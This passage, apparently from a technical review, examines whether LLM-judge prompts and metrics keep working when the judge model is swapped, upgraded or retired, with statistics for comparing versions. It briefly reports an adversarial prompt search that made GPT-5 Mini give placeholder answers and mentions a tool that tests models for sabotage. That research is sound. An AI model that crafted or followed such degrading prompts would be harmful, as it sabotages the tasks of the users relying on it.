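Much of this evidence makes sense if an optimised prompt contains both guidance about the task and corrections for one model's mistakes. Guidance helps any model that would not otherwise follow it, whereas a correction helps only models that make the same mistake, and it can make others overcorrect. When the plain prompt leaves out something essential, as on HotpotQA, the optimiser adds guidance and the gain transfers. When the models already understand the task, as they probably do on ANLI, the optimiser can add little except corrections.

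*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, an Amazon study with 128,000 labelled examples, similarly found that instructions about meaning transferred reliably between model families, while rules about output format needed adapting. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much format rules can matter when they used GEPA in reverse to search for a harmful prompt. The prompt they found added irrelevant trivia to a strict format rule. GPT-5 Mini then ended most replies with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. A judge that misapplies a format rule after a swap could fail just as badly, even if it interprets the criteria correctly.

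The explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies separated the guidance in a prompt from the corrections and transferred each by itself. A result from Vera Zúñiga also suggests caution. He added the same nine tokens to the input of six models and measured how often each model, when always choosing its most likely next token, ended up repeating one token forever. The rate rose to nearly 100% in two models and fell to nearly zero in the other four. He proposed five explanations based on the type of text or model, and each failed when he added more texts or models. He measured repetition rather than accuracy, but his result shows how easily a pattern found in a few models can disappear when more are tested.

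Studies disagree on whether different models prefer the same prompts. Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes tended to favour the same templates for question answering and inference, and used a small model to choose prompts for a larger one. Vera Zúñiga cites earlier work in which the best templates did not transfer even between models in the same family. In another study he cites, different models' rankings of prompts agreed only weakly, at 0.238 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

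### How far this applies to judges

ANLI is the closest of these tasks to judging, because deciding whether a passage supports a statement is much like deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source. The ANLI result therefore suggests that a tuned prompt for a simple, familiar criterion may be of little use with a new judge.

The plain prompt in AutoMetrics, however, is more like the one for HotpotQA. It only asks whether a product description is good or bad, so the judge has no information that these raters dislike quotations from bad reviews. A criterion that mentions this supplies the missing information, and a new judge should be able to use it too. This suggests that the criteria in a metric should transfer better than the selected examples or the warnings against leniency. GrowLoop's optimised rubric lost only 2.4 points when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini, which is consistent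 with this but does not prove it.

If a new model is stricter throughout, accuracy on a task like ANLI changes but Kendall's tau does not, so these studies may overstate the losses for a metric that only ranks outputs. However, human ratings are noisy and often few, unlike the exact answers to programming problems and chess puzzles, so more of a judge prompt's apparent gain is likely to be luck.

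### When the judge changes and the system stays

Teams also use a metric to improve the system it grades. A team that has tuned its chatbot's prompt to score well with one judge may want to know whether that prompt also raises the chatbot's score with another judge. This differs from asking whether the metric agrees with people, because the judge's prompt stays fixed and only the graded answers change.

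Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, studied this with questions from Swiss law exams. Four models answered the questions, and an optimiser rewrote their instructions over six rounds in response to a judge's feedback. The team did this once with Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, and once with DeepSeek-V3, a strict one. Both judges then graded answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the original instructions, in points out of 100:

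| Answering model | Strict judge, tuned on strict | Strict judge, tuned on lenient | Lenient judge, tuned on lenient | Lenient judge, tuned on strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

Every prompt kept some gain under the other judge. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned on the strict judge gained under the lenient one: 7.17 points against 2.31, 3.50 against 1.00, 3.92 against 3.21, and 12.06 against 5.77. Elganayni and colleagues emphasise this difference and recommend tuning with a lenient judge.

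Each of those pairs compares gains on two different judges, which may use the scale differently, so it is safer to compare the two prompts under the same judge. The prompts tuned on the lenient judge's feedback scored higher than the strict-tuned prompts for all four models under the lenient judge, and for three of the four under the strict judge. The sum of the two transfer gaps is −0.63, 2.49, 4.10 and −5.12 for the four models. These average only 0.21, so there is no consistent sign that prompts do better under the judge they were tuned on.

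Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The lenient judge mostly complained about omissions, and the optimiser responded with general advice, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure for the answer. The strict judge objected to things that answers should have left out, and the optimiser responded with narrow prohibitions, including one against straying from a particular article of the Swiss criminal code to two others. These examples fit the explanation, but the study had only two judges, which differ in more than leniency. It also had only one optimisation run for each combination of judge and answering model, so a few lucky runs could have produced part of the pattern.

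These gains don't show that the answers improved by human standards, because both scores come from language models. The team read the answers to ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally more plausible than the originals, but they were all longer too. If both judges favour long answers, a prompt that encourages length will score higher with either one, so testing with a second judge will not reveal the problem. Ryan and colleagues had a better check for their airline agent, which they tuned with an AutoMetrics metric but evaluated on whether it had completed the customer's request.

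## Does a newer or larger judge do better with the prompt unchanged?

Changing the judge can make a metric more accurate even if the prompt fits the new judge less well, because the new model may be a better judge. In the invented example with 17 candidate prompts, the winning prompt's fit to the old judge accounted for 0.027 of its tau. If a new judge raised the tau of every prompt by 0.05, the swapped metric would lose the 0.027 but still gain 0.023 overall. Reoptimising might add more, but the team would already have a better metric without collecting any new ratings.

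*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that newer and larger models generally match human labels better, although the results vary greatly between data sets. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested judges on debate speeches and found that models with more than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) were generally better than smaller ones. The strong judges also tended to give lower scores than people did, so a team that uses a pass mark might have to adjust it after switching to a stronger judge.

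How much a newer model gains depends on what it grades. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges under a common protocol and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. MT-Bench's labels record which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred, while JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct.

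| Judges, from older to newer | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.451, 0.451, 0.457 | 0.309, 0.487, 0.606 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.396, 0.432, 0.376 | 0.325, 0.466, 0.372 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.447, 0.511 | 0.603, 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.440, 0.484 | 0.633, 0.782 |

GPT-5.4's kappa on correctness is almost twice GPT-4o's, but the two models are practically equal on preference. Being able to solve a problem helps a model recognise a wrong solution, but it helps less in predicting which product description people will like. Metrics tuned on human ratings mostly measure preference, so a new model's progress in mathematics or coding is a poor guide to how much switching to it will improve the metric.

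### One prompt, eight judges

Yang and colleagues tested upgrades by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the judge. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They also ran two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for comparison.

Three of the four data sets contain pairs of answers with a human preference: LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead judges), PandaLM (894 pairs on a broad range of subjects) and a sample from Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs). The fourth has 200 answers to technical questions, each with a label on a three-level scale, from the benchmark *Judge's Verdict* (2025). The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the human label, with 95% intervals in brackets:

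| Data set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 (0.416–0.511) | 0.678 (0.632–0.721) | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 (0.751–0.805) | 0.769 (0.740–0.795) | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 (0.604–0.646) | 0.688 (0.667–0.708) | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 (0.526–0.661) | 0.530 (0.461–0.598) | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

A judge almost 19 times as large did much better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena and no better on the other two. The drop on Judge's Verdict was 13 answers out of 200, and the intervals overlap widely. No judge came first on all four data sets.

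Yang and colleagues then compared each model with the next one in its series, in 18 tests. They used the McNemar test, which takes only the examples that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether they split between the judges more unevenly than coin tosses would. The Holm correction allows for the number of tests by lowering the significance threshold, which starts at 0.05/18 for the smallest p-value and rises step by step for the larger ones. Only two of the 18 differences were significant after the correction, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons was significant even without it.

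The gain on LLMBar is weak evidence about upgrades between competent judges, because the smallest model scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.617, and a judge eight times larger than that added only 0.061. On Judge's Verdict, there may have been little left to gain, since the best judge's kappa (0.620) already exceeded the agreement between human annotators (0.562). That doesn't explain the results on PandaLM, where the best judge reached 0.753 and the human figure was 0.920.

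The tests could easily have missed modest improvements. Suppose exactly one of two judges is correct on 42 of the 419 LLMBar pairs. The better judge would have to be correct on at least 28 of those 42, a gain of 3.3 percentage points, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. It would have to be correct on 31, a gain of 4.8 points, for the difference to become the third result to survive the correction. The largest difference between neighbouring MiniMax releases was 2.2 points, so the study is compatible with either small real gains or none.

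Nobody had optimised the prompt for any of these judges, so the study measures the gain from a better judge when there is no fit to lose, or A(none,new) − A(none,old) in the earlier notation. It does not measure the transfer gap. Most of the gains were too small to offset a substantial loss of fit. In a small check with other prompts on LLMBar, the stronger judges' results varied less with the wording, which gives swapping some support.

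### Biases and juries

A better judge may also be less biased. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in each LLMBar pair, the verdict changed on 32.0% of pairs with Qwen3-1.7B and on 11.7% to 14.7% with the MiniMax releases. Adding meaningless padding to an answer produced a bias of 0.547 with Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 with the MiniMax releases.

Across the eight judges, accuracy fell as the flip rate rose (correlation −0.957). This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. Newer releases were not reliably less biased either. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest in its series, was at the top of the MiniMax range for bias. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. It rose from 4.5 points for GPT-4o to 5.3 for GPT-4.1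 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Position bias matters for a metric that compares pairs, but not for one that scores each output separately, as AutoMetrics does.

Instead of replacing a judge, a team could ask it several times and take the majority verdict. This helps only if the votes make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all votes on an example are right or wrong together. In their model, the probability of a correct vote varies between examples according to a beta distribution with parameters

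α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is the accuracy of a single vote. If p is 0.70, three independent votes give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. With ρ = 0.7, the figure is 70.4%, so two of the three calls are almost wasted.

On LLMBar, the measured correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax juries and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 juries. The model's predictions had a median error of 0.008, compared with 0.078 for predictions that assumed independence. Increasing the jury from one to five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. This is not an entirely fair test of juries, because when a judge is usually wrong, the majority of several independent votes is less accurate than a single vote.

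Mixing models from different companies did not make their errors independent either. In an extreme example from *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), OLMo 2 32B compared the coherence of replies to hate speech. Its verdicts had a kappa of 0.764 with those of Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.214 with those of experts, so combining the two models' votes would mostly repeat verdicts that the experts did not share.

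Debate between judges produced larger changes. Pairing Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds raised accuracy on LLMBar by 0.243, to 0.897. But GLM-5.1 reached 0.900 by itself, so the debate result is no reason to keep the weaker judge. Yang and colleagues' program replaced unreadable first-round verdicts with a vote for answer A, and nobody can now check how often this happened because they did not store the raw replies.

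### Successive versions of the same model

The MiniMax series covers only one company's releases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) followed six series of models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. The judges graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the paper compared their grades with human ones from 2019 and 2020.

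They used two fixed methods, UMBRELA and EXAM. UMBRELA is a single prompt that explains the criteria and asks for a grade. In EXAM, a model first writes questions that a relevant passage should answer. The judge then rates how well the passage answers each one, and these ratings determine the grade. The earliest model in each series wrote the questions, and its successors used them unchanged. This is like swapping the judge and keeping the rubric, except that nobody had tuned the questions against human grades.

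The table shows the 2019 results. Exact match is the share of grades identical to the human ones, and r is the correlation with them.

| Change of judge | UMBRELA, exact match | UMBRELA, r | EXAM, exact match | EXAM, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 0.609 to 0.557 | 39.0% to 45.1% | 0.420 to 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 42.7% to 46.7% | 0.580 to 0.594 | 44.8% to 52.3% | 0.324 to 0.322 |
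| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 45.1% to 54.1% | 0.587 to 0.600 | 44.6% to 52.7% | 0.321 to 0.233 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 0.535 to 0.547 | 47.9% to 15.2% | 0.369 to 0.243 |
| Llama 3-8B to Llama 3.1-8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 0.425 to 0.455 | 14.1% to 31.1% | 0.299 to 0.290 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that newer versions are not consistently better judges, and that the same upgrade can help with one method and hurt with the other. GPT-5 Mini is the clearest case. With UMBRELA, the four GPT Mini models' exact match rates were 55.8%, 45.8%, 35.6% and 35.1%, in order of release. UMBRELA reproduces a prompt that researchers developed with an early GPT model, so it may suit later models less well. The study can't confirm this because it includes no prompt made for GPT-5 Mini.

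Exact match and correlation could move in opposite directions. When Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, UMBRELA's exact match fell by 15 points while its correlation rose slightly. The new judge apparently used the four grades differently but was about as good at telling more relevant passages from less relevant ones. Refitting the cut-offs between grades might recover much of that loss. With EXAM and Flash Lite, exact match rose by 8 points and the correlation fell by 0.088. If most passages are irrelevant, a judge can gain exact matches by giving more zeros while getting worse at ranking. Whether these upgrades help therefore depends on whether a team uses its metric to rank outputs or needs the exact grade.

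Averages also hide changes in individual verdicts. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini in UMBRELA, 28.0% of verdicts went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct verdicts, but exact match fell by more than 20 points, which is more than such a loss could cause. The figure is consistent with that fall if it is a share of all verdicts, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. Even in the successful upgrade from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, 5.7% of verdicts went from right to wrong. Random variation cannot explain changes this large, at least for the Gemini Flash models, whose exact match varied by less than 0.1 points between repeated runs.

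EXAM's detailed questions did not reliably protect a metric from such changes. They reduced the share of newly wrong verdicts to 11.5% for the GPT Mini upgrade, but raised it from 4.8% to 11.5% for the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5. To find the causes, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning of the Gemini Flash models. It attributed a third of the errors with EXAM to the new model scoring slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant. The most common cause it found with UMBRELA was too much weight on one detail, which accounted for 31.3% of the errors. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to the same family as the models it diagnosed.

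### A judge that gave nearly every proposal the same score

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied upgrades of judges that score machine-learning research proposals. They measured how far apart a judge's scores were for 12 sound proposals and 12 with flaws reviewers had confirmed. With the prompt unchanged, this separation rose from 1.88 to 3.17 between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 and from 1.00 to 3.92 between Gemma 3 and 4. Moving from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model raised it from 1.78 to 2.12, but moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered it from 3.52 to 3.11.

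Between Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.24. On a larger set of 300 proposals, the new version gave the same score in 93% of cases. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. But it failed to turn that assessment into a suitable score. The failure was specific to the task, since the same model distinguished good from bad in code reviews.

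Zhang and Yang then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and gave it to both versions. The result is a rare example with all four combinations of prompt and judge:

| Separation of sound and flawed proposals | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

The new prompt added 0.68 on the new judge and 0.44 on the old one, so most of the improvement was not specific to the new judge, Mistral Small 3.2. The remaining 0.24 may mean that the original prompt suited the new judge especially badly, but 24 proposals are too few to be sure. The old judge still scored higher than the new one with the new prompt. A team might miss this if it rewrote its prompt after the collapse and reached 0.92, compared with 0.73 before the upgrade.

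### Comparing judges that each have their own prompt

A fixed prompt may favour some judges over others. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by choosing a prompt for each model family. The task was to predict which of two short stories had received more votes on Reddit. The team wrote six prompts, ranging from a bare request for a comparison to a detailed description of what Reddit users like. They tested all six on 500 pairs with a mid-range model from each family, then used the most accurate prompt for the whole family. They also tried automatic prompt optimisers, which produced worse prompts.

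GPT-4.1 agreed with the votes on 70.2% of 2,480 new pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini on 63.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73.1% and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku 67.5%. Larger judges kept a clear advantage when each family had a prompt selected for it. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 (71.0%) and DeepSeek-V3 (70.0%) is within the margin of error.

Fein and colleagues did not publish the accuracy of each prompt with each model family, so the benefit of choosing a prompt separately for each family is unknown. The advantage on Reddit stories also did not carry over to stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with human readers no better than chance.

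Anthropic's Bloom tool generates conversations that test an AI model for unwanted behaviour, such as sabotage, and a judge model scores them. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of 11 candidate judges with human scores for 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues had repeatedly revised the judge's prompts after reading transcripts, and they think these two models did best partly because the revisions addressed the models' particular failures. Ryan and colleagues raise the same concern about AutoMetrics, although Bloom's prompts were optimised by hand. Most of the other judges still correlated acceptably with the human scores. Bloom's developers did not revise the prompts for another judge, so nobody knows how much of Opus 4.1's lead would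 remain if they did.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026) shows that the judge that agrees best with physicians need not be the largest. It adapts HealthBench, a medical benchmark with detailed rubrics, for use in Japan. The researchers compared nine candidate judges with physicians' decisions on whether an answer met each criterion. They measured agreement by balanced F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, came first with 0.851. Claude Opus 5.5 was non-inferior, meaning that any shortfall was within a margin the researchers had set. Gemini 3.8 Flash on a low setting reached 0.846. It trailed Qwen3.8-27B by 0.005, which is less than the 0.007 between the best and worst of Qwen3.8-27B's three runs.

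Neither project reports replacing a judge that was already in use. The translation benchmark DiscoX did replace its judge, but changed the instructions for the translation models at the same time.

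## When a new model is released, should a metric be swapped, refitted or reoptimised?

Ryan and colleagues advise reoptimising a metric when a better model appears, but the upgrade studies don't support a general rule. Some new judges did better with the old prompt, and one gave nearly every research proposal the same score. A team therefore has to test its own metric while the old judge is still available.

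### How long the old judge lasts

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a commercial product, and reports that proprietary models are retired roughly every 12 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a minimum notice of 60 days, and Anthropic gave 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on November 30, 2026. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges in the AutoMetrics study. It announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut the model down on January 14, 2027.

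Microsoft, which hosts models from several companies, normally retires a model 18 months after launch and lets customers test the replacement for about the last 90 days. Microsoft can upgrade a standard deployment automatically unless the customer opts out. When two versions of GPT-4o retired in March 2026, it moved those deployments to GPT-5.1. A metric running on one of them would have had its judge model swapped without anyone on the team deciding to do so. A customer who opts out keeps the old model until its retirement date, when the deployment stops working.

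Teams that run an open model such as Qwen3-32B on their own hardware can keep it as long as they like. Other teams have a few months at most to compare the old judge with the new one. After that, they can't find out how the old metric would have scored new outputs.

### Four versions on the same ratings

Suppose a team has human ratings for 480 product descriptions and a metric that combines the scores of five LLM judges. It uses 80 ratings to build metrics, the number at which agreement levelled off for AutoMetrics, and holds back the other 400 for testing. The held-out ratings must be new to every version, including the old metric. If the team originally tuned the old metric on some of them, the kept and swapped versions get an unfair advantage. The team then prepares four versions:

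1. *Keep.* The old judge scores the 400 held-out descriptions with the old metric.
2. *Swap.* The new judge scores all 480 descriptions, and the rest of the metric stays the same.
3. *Refit.* The team takes the same scores from the new judge, refits the metric on the 80 building descriptions and applies it to the other 400.
4. *Reoptimise.* The team builds a new metric on the 80 descriptions with the new judge, then scores the 400 with it.

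Each version now has a tau on the same 400 descriptions. A paired bootstrap shows how far the differences between these taus could be due to the choice of descriptions. A program randomly draws 400 descriptions from the 400 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then computes all four taus on this draw and records their differences. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an interval for each comparison. The bootstrap is paired because all four versions use the same draw. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples paired items in the same way to compare two models graded by one judge.

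If several ratings belong to the same request or document, the program should draw whole requests or documents, because ratings within one are not independent. In *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) added five graded examples to the prompt of a judge grading students' chemistry answers. This corrected 54 of 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. They did not test whether the gain was statistically significant, because each answer contributed six to eight verdicts, which were therefore not independent.

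Reoptimising takes several runs to even out chance differences, so the team can report the average result or choose one run by how well it does on the ratings used to build the metric. Choosing the run that does best on the held-out ratings would make reoptimising look better than it is.

With AutoMetrics' default of 17 generated judges, the four versions need roughly this many calls to a judge model:

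| Version | Calls to build it | Calls to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 2,000 (old judge) |
| Swap | 0 | 2,000 |
| Refit | 400 | 0 (same scores as the swap) |
| Reoptimise | at least 1,360 per run | 2,000 per run |

The 1,360 calls are for scoring 80 descriptions with 17 judges. Writing the criteria, choosing the examples and optimising the prompt take additional calls. The price per call can matter as much as the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash was five to six times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same grading task.

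### When each version wins

Keeping the old metric makes sense if no version with the new judge beats it and the old judge won't be retired for months. The team doesn't have to change anything now, but it will face the same decision again before the retirement date.

Swapping the model is the better choice if the reoptimised metric is no better, or better by too little to matter, because the swap keeps criteria that the team already knows and has reviewed. This is most likely for rubrics with specific, checkable content, since judges applied them most consistently in the studies of shared rubrics.

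A refit is the right choice when the new judge still ranks outputs well on each criterion but the weighted total ranks them worse than before, as in the earlier example where a compressed scale reversed the order of two descriptions. The team can check this by computing tau for each criterion and for the total with both judges. If only the total's tau has dropped, the problem is probably the weights.

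Reoptimising is the best option when the new judge applies the criteria differently or the old criteria were already poor. It requires extra model calls and an expert to review the new criteria, and the new metric may measure something slightly different. If only one criterion no longer agrees with the human ratings, rewriting that one takes less work than reoptimising the whole metric.

The intervals will often be too wide to show which version is better. The cheaper one is then a sensible default, because an optimiser can make a prompt worse, as it did for some models in the chess study.

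### How many ratings the comparison needs

If a metric's scores have no true correlation with the human ratings and there are no ties, the standard error of tau for n outputs is

SE = √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

For n = 100, this is √(410 / 89,100), or 0.068. Quadrupling the number of outputs roughly halves the error, to 0.033. The error is usually somewhat smaller for a useful metric, because its true correlation isn't zero, but the formula is good enough for planning.

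The comparison depends on the error of a difference between two taus. If both have the same standard error and their errors have a correlation r, then

SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − r)).

Without pairing, r is 0 and the difference is less certain than either tau. Two metrics that score the same outputs in similar ways might have an r of 0.8, an assumed value that the bootstrap replaces with the real one:

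| Held-out outputs | One tau | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.043 |
| 400 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| 1,600 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

If reoptimising improves tau by 0.04, the 95% interval for the improvement would exclude zero only about one time in seven with 100 paired outputs, and slightly less than half the time with 400. To detect the improvement four times out of five, a team would need about 870 paired outputs, or about 4,400 in each of two unpaired samples. Few teams that build a metric from 80 ratings have that many, but such teams can detect a large drop, such as a fall in tau from 0.35 to 0.10.

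For pass/fail metrics, a team can compare the old and new metrics with fewer human ratings by rating only the outputs on which they disagree. When two metrics give an output the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so rating it doesn't help show which is more accurate. Suppose the two metrics score 1,000 unrated outputs and disagree on 120. People rate those 120 without seeing the verdicts, and agree with the new metric 75 times and the old one 45 times. The new metric is therefore right on 30 more of the 1,000 outputs, a gain of 3 percentage points. If the metrics were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The team can't use these ratings to estimate either metric's overall accuracy, because the disputed outputs are not typical.

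### How Verint replaced a model

Casey and colleagues did this kind of testing, although they replaced the model that wrote the answers and kept the judge. Verint's system answers questions from company documents, mostly for call centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. The replacement had to answer correctly, indicate when it could not answer, follow an XML format and be available in six regions at a reasonable price.

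Before comparing any models, the team checked the metrics against human ratings. Three people rated a sample of answers together, without seeing the metrics' results, and agreed on rules for borderline cases as they went. For example, if a question asked for a list, an answer that left out any item counted as wrong. The team then measured each metric's true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it passes.

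On Verint's internal questions, an off-the-shelf relevance metric passed 33 of 40 correct answers and 12 of 14 wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The best metric was a prompt the team wrote, which had Claude 4 Sonnet check each answer against the full source text. It passed 37 of the 40 correct answers and 5 of the 14 wrong ones. The team dropped a third set of questions because it had too few wrong answers to measure a false positive rate.

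The team used this metric and its error rates to compare the candidate models with Claude 3 Haiku on the same questions. It eliminated three models because the 90% intervals for their improvement included zero or lay below it, and others because of their format, speed or style. It chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files. Qwen3-32B's estimated gain was 9.8 percentage points on the internal questions and 6.4 on HotpotQA.

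Up to this point, the candidates had used the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku, apart from some formatting examples added for Qwen3-32B. The team next tried to adapt the prompt to Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's prompt optimiser and with MIPROv2. The table shows the change in correctness compared with the old prompt on the same model, in percentage points with 90% intervals:

| New prompt | Internal questions | HotpotQA |
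|---|---|---|
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | 2.64 (−2.04 to 7.62) | 1.69 (−1.08 to 4.56) |
| By hand, asking for evidence | 1.99 (−2.27 to 6.45) | −0.03 (−2.67 to 2.63) |
| Amazon's optimiser | 2.53 (−1.60 to 7.02) | −3.29 (−6.63 to −0.13) |
| MIPROv2, tuned on the correctness metric | 6.58 (1.68 to 12.16) | −2.15 (−5.89 to 1.42) |
| MIPROv2, tuned on word overlap | 7.99 (3.03 to 13.72) | −0.45 (−4.00 to 3.12) |

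Each figure is a transfer gap for an answering prompt. Both MIPROv2 prompts clearly did better on the internal questions, so Casey and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that none of the adaptations brought a significant improvement. But those prompts also made the model decline to answer more often, in 6.4% and 7.5% of cases instead of 2.1%, and neither improved the results on HotpotQA. No prompt was clearly better on both sets. A team that tested on only one set could easily have made the wrong decision in either direction.

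The study provides only indirect evidence about whether to reoptimise a judge's prompt, because the judge stayed the same. It better supports the procedure of measuring the metric's errors against human ratings and then comparing the alternatives on the same questions. Casey and colleagues point out that a team can reuse the human ratings for other metrics and models. Verint may need to do so soon, because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in the study, from its own platform on June 15, 2026. Amazon and other hosts set their own retirement dates.

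### From judged to true pass rates

A team that reports the share of answers its metric passes needs more than a good ranking. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the metric will pass

observed rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR.

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

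Suppose Verint's metric passes 75% of the answers in each set. Using the study's error rates, the true rates are quite different:

| Questions | TPR | FPR | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.883 | 0.100 | (0.75 − 0.100) / (0.883 − 0.100) | 0.83 |
| Internal | 0.905 | 0.375 | (0.75 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375) | 0.71 |

On HotpotQA, the metric mostly errs by failing correct answers, so the true rate is higher than the observed one. On the internal questions, it passes too many wrong answers.

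These results are less precise than they look because each FPR is estimated from few wrong answers. HotpotQA had eight, and the metric correctly failed all of them. The estimate of 0.100 comes from adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail, (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), a standard way to avoid concluding from eight cases that an error never happens. The FPR for the internal questions is based on 14 wrong answers, and its 90% interval runs from 0.191 to 0.577. Putting those two values into the formula gives a range for the true rate from 0.78 down to 0.53.

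Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 human-rated answers make the interval narrower than 0.1. The metric in that example has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 and passes 30% of answers, which implies a true rate of zero. Fewer ratings are needed in this case because the interval cannot extend below zero. If the same metric passed 70% of answers, an interval that narrow would take about 540 ratings by their formula, split equally between correct and wrong answers. They suggest starting with ten of each and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

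Casey and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each answer was correct given the metric's verdict, starting from the assumption that half of all answers are correct. This pulls the results towards 50%. When the metric passed 73.5% of Nova 2 Lite's answers to the internal questions, they estimated a true rate of 55.9%, whereas the formula above gives 68%. People had judged 40 of the 54 internal answers in the calibration sample correct, so the assumption of one half was probably too low. Their method also shrinks the differences between models. Qwen3-32B's lead over Nova 2 Lite was 8.4 points before correction, 4.9 by their method and about 16 by the formula.

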